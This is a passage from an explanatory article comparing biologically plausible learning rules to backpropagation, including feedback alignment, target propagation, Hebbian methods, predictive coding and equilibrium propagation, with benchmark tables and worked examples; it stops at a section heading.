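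$$\delta_\ell = \phi'_\ell \odot B_\ell\,\delta_L$$

where $\delta_L$ is the error at the output. In fully connected networks, *direct feedback alignment*, or DFA, did almost as well as backpropagation on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. A brain would need only to broadcast the output errors widely, with no chain of return connections from layer to layer.

DFA can also reduce computation. Backpropagation needs a million multiplications to carry the error from one layer of 1,000 neurons back to another, whereas DFA needs 10,000 to send it from ten outputs directly to a layer of that size. The backward pass then takes little more than one multiplication per weight instead of two, so an update takes about as much computation as two forward passes instead of three. But by the cos²θ rule, this saving makes up for a misdirected update only if the update is within about 35°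 of the gradient. Ordinary feedback alignment saves no computation, because multiplying by a random matrix takes as much work as multiplying by the correct one.

### The 2018 scaling test

For several years, nearly all the evidence for these methods came from easy tasks. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) reported the first systematic test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It compared backpropagation with feedback alignment, DFA and three versions of target propagation, a method covered in the next section that gives each layer a desired activity instead of an error. Difference target propagation (DTP) used a true gradient for the last hidden layer. A simplified version (SDTP) removed that gradient, and an auxiliary-output version (AO-SDTP) added random extra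 outputs so the feedback could carry more information. Each version trained its forward and feedback weights either alternately or in parallel.

Bartunov and colleagues used fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from the whole layer below, and locally connected ones, in which each neuron receives input from a small patch. Locally connected networks resemble the visual system more closely than convolutional networks do, because they don't require distant synapses to hold identical values. The CIFAR-10 networks had three fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons, or three locally connected layers followed by a fully connected one. The ImageNet network had seven locally connected layers. They chose designs that suited difference target propagation (DTP), tried 60 random settings for each method, and reported the best result from up to 500 passes through the data.

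The table gives test errors in per cent. "Full" means fully connected, "local" means locally connected, and a dash means no reported result.

| Method | MNIST, full | MNIST, local | CIFAR-10, full | CIFAR-10, local | ImageNet, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.48 | 1.17 | 41.32 | 32.41 | 71.43 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.85 | 1.26 | 41.97 | 37.44 | 93.08 |
| DFA | 2.75 | 2.05 | 47.80 | 44.41 | – |
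| DTP, alternating | 1.83 | 1.46 | 42.32 | 39.47 | 99.36 |
| DTP, parallel | 2.86 | 1.52 | 59.14 | 39.47 | 98.34 |
| SDTP, alternating | 2.28 | 1.90 | 54.27 | 45.66 | – |
| SDTP, parallel | 3.52 | 1.98 | 55.32 | 46.63 | 99.28 |
| AO-SDTP, alternating | 1.86 | 1.91 | 45.40 | 40.21 | – |
| AO-SDTP, parallel | 2.93 | 1.92 | 47.11 | 40.05 | – |

On MNIST, feedback alignment was within half a percentage point of backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, it did about as well as backpropagation in the fully connected network but was five points worse in the locally connected one. In that network, backpropagation misclassified only 0.8% of the training images, while feedback alignment misclassified 17.5%. So feedback alignment failed to fit the training data, rather than fitting it and generalising badly.

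On ImageNet, the alternatives hardly learned. Feedback alignment, the best of them, had an error only seven percentage points below the 99.9% expected from random guessing. Direct feedback alignment (DFA) needs a connection from every output to every hidden neuron, so the networks ran out of memory on a chip with 16 gigabytes.

Backpropagation in convolutional networks, which share weights, reached errors of 1.01% on MNIST, 31.87% on CIFAR-10 and 63.93% on ImageNet. Sharing weights therefore reduced backpropagation's error a little on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by more than seven points on ImageNet. Even without weight sharing, backpropagation did far better on ImageNet than every alternative, so the locally connected design was not the main cause of the alternatives' high errors.

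Bartunov and colleagues cautioned that engineers had spent years finding network designs and settings that work well with backpropagation, and that the alternatives might do better with similar effort. They also considered the objection that a brain has advantages their networks lacked, such as inborn structure. They replied that people learn complex tasks that have little to do with human evolution, which suggests that the brain has a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm. A proposed algorithm that fails badly on such tasks is then a poor candidate, even if the brain has other advantages. By this reasoning, the ImageNet result is evidence against plain feedback alignment as a theory of the brain, but not against approximate gradients in general, because feedback can be separate from the forward weights without being random.

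### Feedback with the right signs

In *sign-symmetry*, each feedback connection matches the sign of the forward weight but not necessarily its size. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this method on ImageNet with standard convolutional networks in *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, its error was 37.9%, compared with 33.1% for backpropagation and 90.5% for feedback alignment. In AlexNet, an older network, its error was 47.6%, slightly better than backpropagation's 49.2%.

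Signs alone keep much of the information in the weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, a matrix of their signs lies only about 37° from the original matrix. Even so, these results are better than the calculation for deep networks suggests. AlexNet has eight layers, and an error that turned 37° at each step would reach the first layer about 78° from the correct direction, where the cos²θ rule guarantees about 4% of normal progress. AlexNet did much better than this minimum. Shortcuts that carry signals past some layers might protect the error signal in ResNet-18, but Xiao and colleagues point out that AlexNet has none. They also found that the last three layers moved closer to their feedback during training, while earlier layers moved away from it.

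On a harder task, finding objects in photographs from the COCO dataset, sign-symmetry fell somewhat further behind backpropagation, even though Xiao and colleagues used exact backpropagation in the last layers. They took their settings from work on backpropagation, so sign-symmetry might do better with settings chosen for it.

To use sign-symmetry, a brain would need forward and feedback connections that run between the same groups of cells and have matching signs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that chemical signals could guide axons into this arrangement during development, and propose a wiring scheme that experiments could test. The signs also have to stay the same during learning, which is easier for real neurons than for artificial ones because most real neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit them all. Excitatory and inhibitory cells would still have to be wired together correctly,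 and nobody has shown that brains do this.

### Feedback that learns to match

Feedback connections could instead start out random and learn the strengths of the forward ones. Akrout and colleagues built two circuits for this in which each synapse uses only signals that reach it.

The first is the *weight mirror*, which relies on noise. The small network in the first section had two hidden neurons, with weights of 2 and −1 to the output. If each hidden neuron's activity is randomly and independently 1 or −1, and the output neuron adds up its weighted inputs, the four possible outputs are 1, 3, −3 and −1. Multiplying each output by the first neuron's activity and averaging the products gives 2. Doing the same with the second neuron gives −1. A feedback synapse that strengthens in proportion to this product therefore learns the forward weight without direct access to it. In matrix form, for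 noise *x* with variance σ² and a response *y* = *Wx*, the average of $xy^T$ is $\sigma^2W^T$. The feedback weights must also decay in some way, to erase their starting values and stop them from growing without limit.

The noise method that Ikemoto published in 2026, covered in the previous section, relies on the same statistical fact.

A brain with weight mirrors would need two modes. In one, it would perceive and learn as usual. In the other, forward neurons would fire noisily and drive the matching feedback neurons strongly enough to make them fire in the same pattern. Akrout and colleagues suggest that these modes could correspond to waking and sleep, or to practising a task and pausing. Because the mirror learns from noise, it could tune feedback before birth.

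The second circuit uses a rule that Kolen and Pollack proposed in 1994. If a forward weight and the matching feedback weight always receive the same change, and both decay by the same fraction λ at each step, the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − λ at each step. With λ = 0.001, the difference falls to 37% of its initial value after 1,000 steps and to under 1% after 5,000. Their original scheme sent each change to both weights, which is no more plausible for a brain than sending the weights themselves. Akrout and colleagues noticed that the two synapses could compute the change separately, because each change is the product of an activity in the forward path and an error in the feedback path. The forward synapse receives the activity as its input and the error as its teaching signal, and the feedback synapse receives them the other way round.

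The Kolen-Pollack circuit needs matched pairs of forward and feedback neurons, connections between their paths, and synapses in different places that learn and decay at the same rates, though it doesn't need a separate mode. Akrout and colleagues note that fast decay brings the forward and feedback weights together sooner but may interfere with learning. They have no proof that a good compromise always exists.

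They tested both circuits on ImageNet in 2019, alongside the earlier methods. The figures are test errors in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 30.1 | 22.9 |
| Kolen-Pollack | 29.2 | 23.9 |
| Weight mirror | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| Sign-symmetry | 39.2 | 33.8 |
| Feedback alignment | 97.4 | 98.9 |

The alignment angles explain the failure of feedback alignment well. Separate feedback connections alone cannot explain it, because all four alternatives use them in the same networks. In ResNet-50, weight mirrors kept the error signals within 25° of the correct ones in every layer, where the cos²θ rule guarantees at least 82% of normal progress. The Kolen-Pollack circuit brought the angles close to zero within 20 passes through the data. The weight mirror's angles grew toward the input, as expected when small mismatches accumulate from layer to layer.

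But the weight mirror turned out to be fragile. In *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020), Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues rebuilt it for ResNet-18 and got an error of 36.5% instead of about 30%. Trying 824 combinations of settings reduced the error only to 35.9%. When they applied the settings to other network designs, training failed completely.

Their analysis of a single pair of weights explains why. The noise strengthens the two weights at a rate that depends on the square of the incoming activity, while decay weakens them at a fixed rate. If decay is too weak, the weights grow without limit, and if it is too strong, they shrink to zero. They stay stable only when the two rates match exactly. Kunin and colleagues found layers with growing, shrinking and stable weights in one ResNet-18 network.

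They then designed a more stable local rule, *information alignment*, which adds a term that limits how strongly the feedback path responds. It worked across several network designs without retuning, but fell further behind backpropagation as networks became deeper. Non-local rules that let feedback weights estimate the forward weights did match backpropagation, even when the estimates were noisy. It is not known whether brains have a mechanism for making such estimates.

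Learned feedback therefore weakens, but does not remove, the case that exact gradients give machines a large advantage. If a brain can keep its feedback within 25° of the correct direction, it learns almost as much per update as it would with exact gradients. But it would also have to use operations on the feedback synapses, and the weight mirror needs periods of noisy firing in which the forward weights do not learn. The published comparisons give accuracy after a fixed number of passes through the data and leave out this extra computation. They also used convolutional networks, so they don't establish that learned feedback would succeed in the locally connected networks that Bartunov and colleagues used.

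### DFA in newer networks

DFA also interests engineers because it can send errors to all layers at once, whereas under backpropagation each layer has to wait for the layer above it. In 2020, Launay and colleagues used DFA to train several modern architectures, including transformers, the design behind today's large language models. However, later tests found large gaps in performance between networks trained with DFA and those trained with backpropagation.

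*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that Nøkland's direct feedback alignment (DFA) cannot avoid. The correct feedback to an early layer depends on which later neurons are active, which changes from one image to the next, but DFA uses the same matrix for every image. Even the best fixed matrix would therefore be wrong much of the time, and more so when there are more layers between that layer and the output. The weight mirror and the Kolen-Pollack circuit are less exposed to this problem because they pass errors back one layer at a time and take account of each layer's current activity.

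Lin and colleagues replace the fixed matrix with a small helper network attached to each hidden layer. The helper learns to predict the right answer from that layer's activity. Its slope at the current activity converts the output error into an error signal for the layer, and this slope changes from image to image.

They tested this nonlinear version on image recognition with ResNet-32, a 32-layer convolutional network, and ViT-Tiny, a small transformer. They divided each network into modules, sent errors to the modules by DFA, and used ordinary backpropagation inside each module, so a network with more modules depends less on backpropagation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

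| Network and dataset | Modules | Backpropagation | DFA | Nonlinear DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 68.0 | 27.2 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 16 | 68.0 | 15.2 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-32, ImageNet | 3 | 69.2 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 3 | 73.6 | 0.7 | 66.3 |

The nonlinear version recovered much of the lost accuracy. But on ImageNet it remained seven or eight percentage points behind full backpropagation, even though backpropagation still handled most of the training inside three large modules. In the 16-module network, which replaced more of backpropagation, it was more than 17 points behind. It matched backpropagation on two shallower networks: AlexNet on CIFAR-100 (61.7% versus 61.3%) and a four-layer convolutional network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (93.5% versus 93.4%).

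The helper network also has a drawback as a theory of the brain, because computing its slope requires sending signals back through its own forward weights. This reintroduces weight transport on a smaller scale.

Other recent methods keep the feedback linear but train it. Direct Kolen-Pollack, which adapts the Kolen-Pollack idea to DFA, raised AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.0% to 58.0% in Lin and colleagues' tests. In the four-module ResNet-32, however, it reached only 21.8%, worse than fixed random feedback. FDFA, which learns its feedback from the forward gradients described in the previous section, reached 49.1% in the same ResNet-32. GrAPE, a 2026 method by Caillon and colleagues, also measures slopes during the forward pass and uses them to align the feedback with the network's true slopes, known as its Jacobian. According to Lin and colleagues, these methods still fall short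 of backpropagation in deep networks.

Lin and colleagues estimated that a backward pass through ResNet-32 takes 3.45 milliseconds with backpropagation, 0.24 with DFA and 0.78 with nonlinear DFA. They used the time of the slowest hidden layer, assuming that all layers run in parallel. Running layers in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so DFA's 14-fold speed gain doesn't mean that it learns 14 times as much per operation.

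Special hardware could reduce the time and energy each operation takes. When light scatters through a disordered material, the material multiplies the incoming signal by a large random matrix. That matrix is hard to adjust, which would make it useless for backpropagation, but plain DFA needs only a fixed random matrix. Lin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wang and colleagues, who used such optical processors to train large modern networks, and credit the approach with much higher throughput and energy efficiency than backpropagation on conventional chips. The light performs only the feedback multiplication, though, and doing that faster does not improve the direction of the updates.

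## How well does learning work when each layer has its own target or objective?

Two methods that give layers their own targets or objectives have nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet photographs. One uses many times more computation per update than backpropagation, and the other still uses backpropagation inside small blocks of layers. Rules that rely solely on signals at the synapse have come close to backpropagation only on much easier tasks.

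### Target propagation

*Target propagation* sends each layer a desired activity instead of an error. The layer then changes its weights to move its activity toward the target. Because a target is a level of activity, it never has to be a negative firing rate, which avoids one of the difficulties from the first section.

The output layer's target is its current activity moved slightly down the gradient of the error. Every other layer gets its target from the layer above, through feedback connections trained to approximately invert the forward computation. If $f_\ell$ maps the activity of layer ℓ − 1 to that of layer ℓ, the feedback function $g_\ell$ maps it back, and the target for the lower layer is $\hat h_{\ell-1} = g_\ell(\hat h_\ell)$. To train the feedback weights, the network adds noise to a layer's activity, sends the result up one layer and back down, and adjusts the weights so that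 the reconstruction is closer to the noisy activity.

A learned inverse is never perfect, and small errors in it can give a neuron the wrong target. Suppose a neuron with activity 3 drives the next neuron through a weight of 2, giving it an activity of 6. The correct feedback would multiply 6 by 0.5 to recover 3, but the learned feedback multiplies it by 0.4. The lower neuron's target is then 2.4, so learning pulls its activity away from 3 even if 6 is already the right answer.

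Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Difference Target Propagation*, fixed this by sending down only the difference that the new target makes:

$$\hat h_{\ell-1} = h_{\ell-1} + g_\ell(\hat h_\ell) - g_\ell(h_\ell).$$

When the upper neuron is at its target, the last two terms cancel and the lower neuron stays at 3. If the upper target is 5, the lower target is 3 + 0.4 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 2.6. This would bring the upper neuron to 5.2, closing four fifths of the gap despite the flawed inverse. Any feedback weight between 0 and 1 would bring the upper neuron closer to its target here. Lee and colleagues proved a general version of this for small differences.

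In a network with seven hidden layers, their method had an error of 1.94% on MNIST, compared with 1.86% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 50.7%, three points lower than backpropagation's. The method did worse when the hidden neurons passed on zero for negative sums, as in the first section's example. Its MNIST error rose to 3.15%, while backpropagation's fell to 1.62%. These networks also used an ordinary gradient at the last hidden layer, as did the standard version that Bartunov and colleagues tested.

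Target propagation can train networks whose neurons send all-or-nothing signals, like the spikes of neurons in the brain. This is an advantage over exact gradients, because a signal that jumps between off and on has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an exact gradient carries no information back through it. Engineers usually get around this by using an artificial slope for the jump. Lee and colleagues instead used targets to train a network of random on-off neurons and got an error of 1.54% on MNIST, compared with 1.71% for backpropagation with the artificial slope.

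### Can an inverse beat the gradient?

Backpropagation sends errors back by multiplying them by the forward weights, whereas target propagation in effect divides by them. In the first section's network, the output was 1.5 and the right answer was 1. The smallest change in the hidden activities that removes this error lowers A from 1 to 0.8 and raises B from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes the output 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1. With a single output, backpropagation always gives the same direction of change.

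With several outputs, the directions given by backpropagation and the inverse can differ greatly. Suppose two hidden neurons each drive their own output, through weights of 10 and 1, and both outputs are too high by 1. Backpropagation gives error signals of 10 and 1. The inverse lowers the activities by 0.1 and 1, which removes both errors. The two directions are 79° apart, the same angle as in the earlier example where the gradient pointed away from the solution.

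Gauss-Newton optimisation treats the network as linear around its current state and solves for the change that would remove the error. In *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation*, Meulemans, Carzaniga and colleagues (2020) proved that target propagation computes its targets by an approximate form of this method. The proof assumes that every layer is invertible, that the network learns from one example at a time with a squared error, and that the output target lies very close to the current output. Ordinary gradient descent then adjusts the weights to move each layer's output toward its target, so the procedure is a hybrid of the two methods.

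If the result held widely, a brain that used targets might take better steps than the exact gradient provides. Roulet and Harchaoui (2021), in *Target Propagation via Regularized Inversion*, object that all optimisation methods coincide as their step sizes approach zero, so a proof about that limit shows little. This objection is overstated, because the directions in the example stay 79° apart however short the steps are. But Gauss-Newton is appealing in practice because it allows long steps, which the proof does not cover.

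A more serious problem is that real networks are not invertible, partly because their layers differ in width. Inverting them one layer at a time can then give the wrong answer even when each inverse is the best available. For example, a neuron might feed two exact copies of itself, with an output that depends only on the first copy. To raise the output by 1, the best inverse of the last step raises the first copy by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. No change in the original neuron can do that, so the next inverse gives the closest match, which is to raise the neuron by a half. The output then rises by only a half, although raising the neuron by 1 would have raised the output by 1.

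Meulemans and colleagues showed that difference target propagation has this fault, and that a substantial part of its weight changes therefore has no effect on the output. Their repair sends the noise all the way to the output and back, so that the feedback learns to invert the whole path. They also tried direct feedback connections from the output to each hidden layer. To test how well the signals travelled, they froze all forward weights except those into the first of five hidden layers. The MNIST error was 4.4% with backpropagation, 6.4% with the repaired feedback in its simplest direct form, and 10.6% with the original method.

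The gains were smaller when every layer could learn. On CIFAR-10, the direct version had 50.4% error in a fully connected network, compared with 51.7% for the original and 45.6% for backpropagation. In a small convolutional network, its error was slightly lower than backpropagation's (24.0% against 24.4%). The repair needs a separate period for each hidden layer in which only that layer is noisy, and Meulemans and colleagues doubt that a brain could coordinate this.

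### Targets that imitate backpropagation

The best results so far came from training the feedback to copy the forward weights instead of inverting them. *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets* (Ernoult, Normandin and colleagues, 2022) did this while keeping the difference formula.

A single connection shows what changes. Let the forward weight be *w* and the feedback weight be ω. Noise ε that goes up and comes back returns as ω*w*ε. The older rule makes this match the original noise, so it minimises (ω*w* − 1)² and settles at ω = 1/*w*. The new rule minimises, on average,

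$$-\,\omega w + \tfrac12\,\omega^2,$$

which is lowest at ω = *w*. The first term rewards feedback that returns the noise strongly, and the second, which the network measures by sending separate noise down from the upper layer, stops ω from growing without limit. For a forward weight of 2, the old feedback weight would be 0.5 and the new one 2. Targets sent through such feedback differ from the current activities by an amount proportional to backpropagation's error signals. Unlike the repair by Meulemans and colleagues, the rule also works one layer at a time.

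In a four-layer network with random forward weights, the new rule's updates were within about 35° of backpropagation's, an angle at which the cos²θ rule guarantees two thirds of normal progress. With the Gauss-Newton version, the angle reached 79° in some layers. The table shows percentage accuracy after training. The last row uses ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and its figures come from a single run.

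| Network and dataset | Backpropagation | Ernoult and colleagues | Gauss-Newton targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, CIFAR-10 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| Six layers, CIFAR-10 | 89.1 | 89.4 | – |
| Six layers, ImageNet 32 × 32 | 37.5 | 36.8 | – |

The nine-point lead in the first row probably overstates the advantage of the new targets, because the two kinds of target were tested with different neuron responses and optimisers. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a network of the same shape with the response used for the Gauss-Newton targets, backpropagation reached only 75.6%. The other columns give a fairer comparison with backpropagation, and the difference there is small.

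The method needs much more computation than backpropagation. For every batch of images, each layer's feedback weights went through 20 to 60 rounds of training. By a rough count, one round takes at least four multiplications per weight, two to pass noise up and down and two to work out the changes. On the ImageNet task, which used 25 to 60 rounds, this comes to 100 to 240 multiplications per weight, compared with three for a full backpropagation update. The method therefore learns nearly as much from each example but, on this count, 30 to 80 times less per operation.

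Ernoult and colleagues suggest that the repeated rounds may still be plausible in a brain, because local loops have short fibres and short delays. That would save time, but it would not reduce the number of synaptic operations. Tuning the method for less computation instead of for accuracy might also greatly reduce the number of rounds, since the forward weights change only slightly between batches.

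One way to avoid the extra computation of training the feedback weights is to leave them fixed. According to *The brain as a blueprint*, this variant often does better than standard difference target propagation, in which the feedback weights keep learning. But the standard version compares poorly with backpropagation on hard tasks, so this result doesn't show that fixed feedback would match backpropagation. Broad guarantees that difference target propagation will converge are also still an open problem, according to *Multiplicative learning from observation-prediction ratios* (2025).

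### Training one block at a time

Unlike target propagation, *greedy layerwise training* carries no information down from the network's output. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trained a convolutional network by adding one layer at a time. They trained each new layer together with a small classifier to name the object in the picture. They then froze the layer, removed its classifier, and trained the next layer on the frozen layer's activity.

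Adding a layer need not make the training error worse, because the new layer could copy its input and the new classifier could compute the same output as the old one. But an early layer may discard a detail that a later one needs, and it gets no feedback from the later layer to correct this. Belilovsky and colleagues reduced this risk by shrinking images in a way that rearranges the pixels instead of discarding any.

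With the simplest classifier, which averages the layer's activity over the image and takes weighted sums, their network did better on ImageNet than AlexNet. With up to two extra hidden layers in each temporary classifier, they trained VGG-11, an 11-layer network, to the same accuracy as ordinary backpropagation. This result, striking after the 2018 scaling test, means that a network of this size can learn well without errors travelling through all of it.

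Errors still have to travel back through each block. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes such methods as backpropagation applied layer by layer. Even in the simplest version, the hidden layer's error returns through the classifier's own weights, so one set of connections still requires weight transport. The best version passes errors back through up to three sets of connections. A brain would also need to deliver the correct answer to every layer.

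Greedy training can take more or less computation than backpropagation. In a network with eight layers of equal size, backpropagation does three multiplications per weight, or 24 units of work. If each greedy stage needs as many passes through the data as a full run of backpropagation, a greedy learner that reruns all the frozen layers at every stage does 36 units of forward work and 8 of weight updates, for a total of 44. If it stores the frozen layers' activity instead, the total falls to 16. These figures exclude the temporary classifiers, which take little computation in the simplest version but not when they have hidden layers of their own.

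### Learning from signals at the synapse

The oldest rules that are local to the synapse, and not just to a block of layers, are *Hebbian*: a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together. In its plainest form such a synapse can only grow, so Lv and colleagues give a version with a brake,

$$\Delta w = \eta\, y\,(x - w),$$

where *x* is the incoming activity, *y* the receiving neuron's activity and η the learning rate. Each active neuron shifts its weights toward the current input, and it gradually becomes a detector for a pattern that it meets often.

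This rule does not use an error signal, so it may learn patterns that are common but not useful. For example, a network that sees many photographs of birds may learn a lot about sky. All the neurons in a layer may also learn the same pattern unless they compete. In SoftHebb, a modern Hebbian method, this competition is gradual, and the neurons that respond most strongly to an input learn the most from it. Lv and colleagues describe its layers as building a statistical model of their inputs without labels. To update a synapse, SoftHebb needs the activities on either side of it and the level of competition within the layer.

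In 2022, Journé and colleagues used SoftHebb to train networks with up to five hidden layers and an ordinary classifier on top. The networks reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only about 27% on ImageNet. Belilovsky and colleagues report a similar drop for hand-designed image features, from 82% on CIFAR-10 to 17.4% on ImageNet. Features not trained for the task can therefore look competitive on small photographs, so a good CIFAR-10 score is weak evidence that a rule solves credit assignment in deep networks.

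A layer can learn more useful features if it has to predict its own activity from one moment to the next. Successive glimpses usually show the same object, so features that stay the same between them tend to describe the object instead of the lighting or the angle. But a neuron that never fires is perfectly predictable, so a layer trained only to predict could switch off entirely. *Contrastive* methods prevent this by also training the layer so that its activity for one scene does not predict its activity for another.

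Illing and colleagues turned this into a synaptic rule in 2021. Each layer learns to make its predictions fit when the gaze stays on the same scene and fail when it moves to a new one. A synapse needs the activities of its two neurons, a prediction from within the layer, and a broadcast signal that marks whether the scene has changed. Halvagal and Zenke's 2023 rule doesn't need the counterexamples. One term keeps each neuron's activity steady from moment to moment, a Hebbian term keeps the neuron from falling silent, and a third term discourages neurons in the same layer from duplicating one another. Deep layers learned useful features when both groups tested their rules on small photographs, but neither rule was tested on ImageNet.

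Hinton's 2022 *forward-forward* algorithm also works by contrast, but it can use labels. The network sees real examples, such as an image marked with its correct label, and false ones, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer learns to make the sum of its squared activities, called "goodness", high for real examples and low for false ones. It then rescales its activities to a fixed goodness before passing them on, because otherwise the next layer could distinguish real from false examples using the previous layer's goodness alone.

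The rule turns out to be nearly Hebbian. Let *p* be the layer's estimate, based on its goodness, of the probability that the example is real. Following the gradient of the layer's own objective gives

$$\Delta w \propto (1-p)\,y\,x \ \text{ for a real example,} \qquad \Delta w \propto -p\,y\,x \ \text{ for a false one.}$$

A synapse's update depends on the activities of the two neurons it connects, one number shared by the whole layer, and a broadcast signal indicating whether the example is real. The layer follows the exact gradient of its own objective, and no error passes through another layer's weights. It remains uncertain whether high goodness in the early layers helps the later ones, and this cannot be determined from the alignment angle within a layer.

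On MNIST, Hinton's networks had an error of about 1.4%, close to what backpropagation achieves in similar fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10, their error was a few percentage points higher than backpropagation's. The algorithm also doesn't save computation, because it needs a real and a false example, and each takes one multiplication per weight to run forward and one to update. That makes four per pair, compared with three for one example under backpropagation. The most accurate way to classify a new image is to try every label and pick the one with the highest goodness, which takes ten forward passes for ten digits and would take a thousand for ImageNet's categories.

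## How much extra computation does learning by settling need?

On ordinary computers, learning by settling usually takes at least ten times as many operations as backpropagation, and in one early study it took about a hundred times as many. In settling, the activities in a network adjust to one another over many steps until they stop changing. In most versions, the weights change only after that. Settling appeals to neuroscientists because errors spread through the same local interactions that produce the network's activity, so the network needs no separate backward pass.

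The two main methods of learning by settling are predictive coding and equilibrium propagation. In 2026, a combination of them came within about one percentage point of backpropagation on full-size ImageNet photographs. The main doubt is therefore about the extra computation and whether a brain would have to do it.

### Predictive coding

Rao and Ballard proposed predictive coding in 1999 as a theory of the visual cortex. In their theory, higher areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas pass up only what the prediction missed. To compare the idea with backpropagation, researchers reverse the direction, so that each layer predicts the next one, from the image to the label. Each neuron has an activity and an error, which is its activity minus the prediction. Half the sum of the squared errors is the network's *energy*:

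$$F = \frac12\sum_{\ell}|\varepsilon_\ell|^2,\qquad \varepsilon_\ell = h_\ell - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $f_\ell$ is the forward computation of layer ℓ. Training starts with an ordinary forward pass, after which every error is zero. The training program then fixes the output at the right answer, which puts all the error in the last layer. The hidden activities now move downhill in energy for *T* steps:

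$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - \gamma\left[\varepsilon_\ell - W_{\ell+1}^{T}(\phi'_{\ell+1}\odot\varepsilon_{\ell+1})\right]$$

Here γ is the step size. The first term in the brackets pulls a neuron toward its prediction, and the second moves it in the direction that reduces errors in the next layer. Finally, each weight changes in proportion to the error of the receiving neuron and the activity arriving at the synapse:

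$$\Delta W_\ell = \eta\,(\phi'_\ell\odot\varepsilon_\ell)\,h_{\ell-1}^{T}.$$

In the small network from the first section, A had an activity of 1, B had 0.5, and the output was 1.5 instead of 1. Fixing the output at 1 gives it an error of −0.5. With γ = 0.1, this error shrinks to −0.25 after one step, −0.15 after two and −0.11 after three, as part of it moves to A and B. The network settles with errors of −1/12 at the output, −1/6 at A and 1/12 at B.

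Backpropagation's error signals for the same neurons were 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The settled errors are in exactly the same proportions but a sixth of the size. Their signs are opposite because predictive coding subtracts the prediction from the activity. The updates differ slightly from backpropagation's because A has moved to 0.83 and B to 0.58, and the updates to the weights into the output use these new activities. The alignment angle between the two sets of updates is about 2 degrees.

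Larger steps would speed up settling, but only to a point. In this network, any step size above 1/3 makes the activities swing more and more widely.

The update for the activities contains $W_{\ell+1}^{T}$, so predictive coding also needs return connections that match the forward ones. Zahid and colleagues argue that this match is easier to achieve in predictive coding than in backpropagation, because the forward and return synapses join the same two neurons and have access to the same two activities. A simple Hebbian rule would change both synapses equally, so with weight decay they would come to match, as in the Kolen-Pollack circuit.

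The version of Rao and Ballard's scheme that matches backpropagation reverses the direction of prediction. Zahid and colleagues report that networks predicting in the original direction, from label to image, do not get above 80% accuracy on MNIST. They also point out that the original direction fits cortical anatomy better, since connections from higher areas tend to modulate activity while connections from lower areas drive it. Evidence that the cortex uses the original scheme would therefore not show that it uses the reversed version.

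### Equilibrium propagation

In predictive coding, each neuron needs an error as well as an activity. Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, showed how a network can do without separate errors by comparing two settled states. Their network is a variant of the Hopfield network, in which every connection has the same strength in both directions. Its energy is

$$E = \sum_i\left(\frac{u_i^2}{2} - b_i r_i\right) - \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,r_i r_j$$

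where $u_i$ is the state of neuron *i*, $r_i$ the firing rate that this state produces, and $b_i$ the neuron's bias, a constant input. The last sum counts each pair of neurons once.

In the *free phase*, the input stays fixed and the rest of the network settles to a state of low energy, which gives the prediction. In the *nudged phase*, a weak force pulls the output toward the right answer. The network now lowers $E + \beta C$, where *C* is the output error and β the strength of the nudge. The disturbance spreads back from the output, and the network settles again nearby. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the nudged state (marked β) and the free one (marked 0):

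$$\Delta W_{ij} \propto \frac{r_i^{(\beta)}r_j^{(\beta)} - r_i^{(0)}r_j^{(0)}}{\beta}.$$

A synapse strengthens if its two neurons are more active together in the nudged state than in the free one. Scellier and Bengio proved that this rule becomes exact gradient descent as β approaches zero, provided the network settles fully each time.

The size of the nudge, β, affects the accuracy of the update. Suppose a single connection with a weight of 1.5 carries an input of 1 to an output neuron, and the right answer is 1. The free output is 1.5, and the exact update is proportional to −0.5. With β = 0.1, the nudged output is 1.455, so the rule gives (1.455 − 1.5)/0.1 = −0.455, which is 9% too small. A *centred* version replaces the free state with one nudged the opposite way. That state has an output of 1.556, so the rule gives (1.455 − 1.556)/0.2 = −0.505, which is only 1% too large.

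A brain would have to remember one state while it settled into the other. Scellier and Bengio suggest that synapses could avoid this by changing only during the nudged phase, in proportion to how fast the product of their two neurons' firing rates rises. Each synapse's total change would then be proportional to the difference between that product at the end of the phase and at the start. They relate this to spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the finding that a synapse's change depends on which of its two neurons fires first.

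In tests, networks with one to three hidden layers fitted the MNIST training data perfectly and misclassified 2 to 3% of new digits.

### When predictive coding gives the exact gradient

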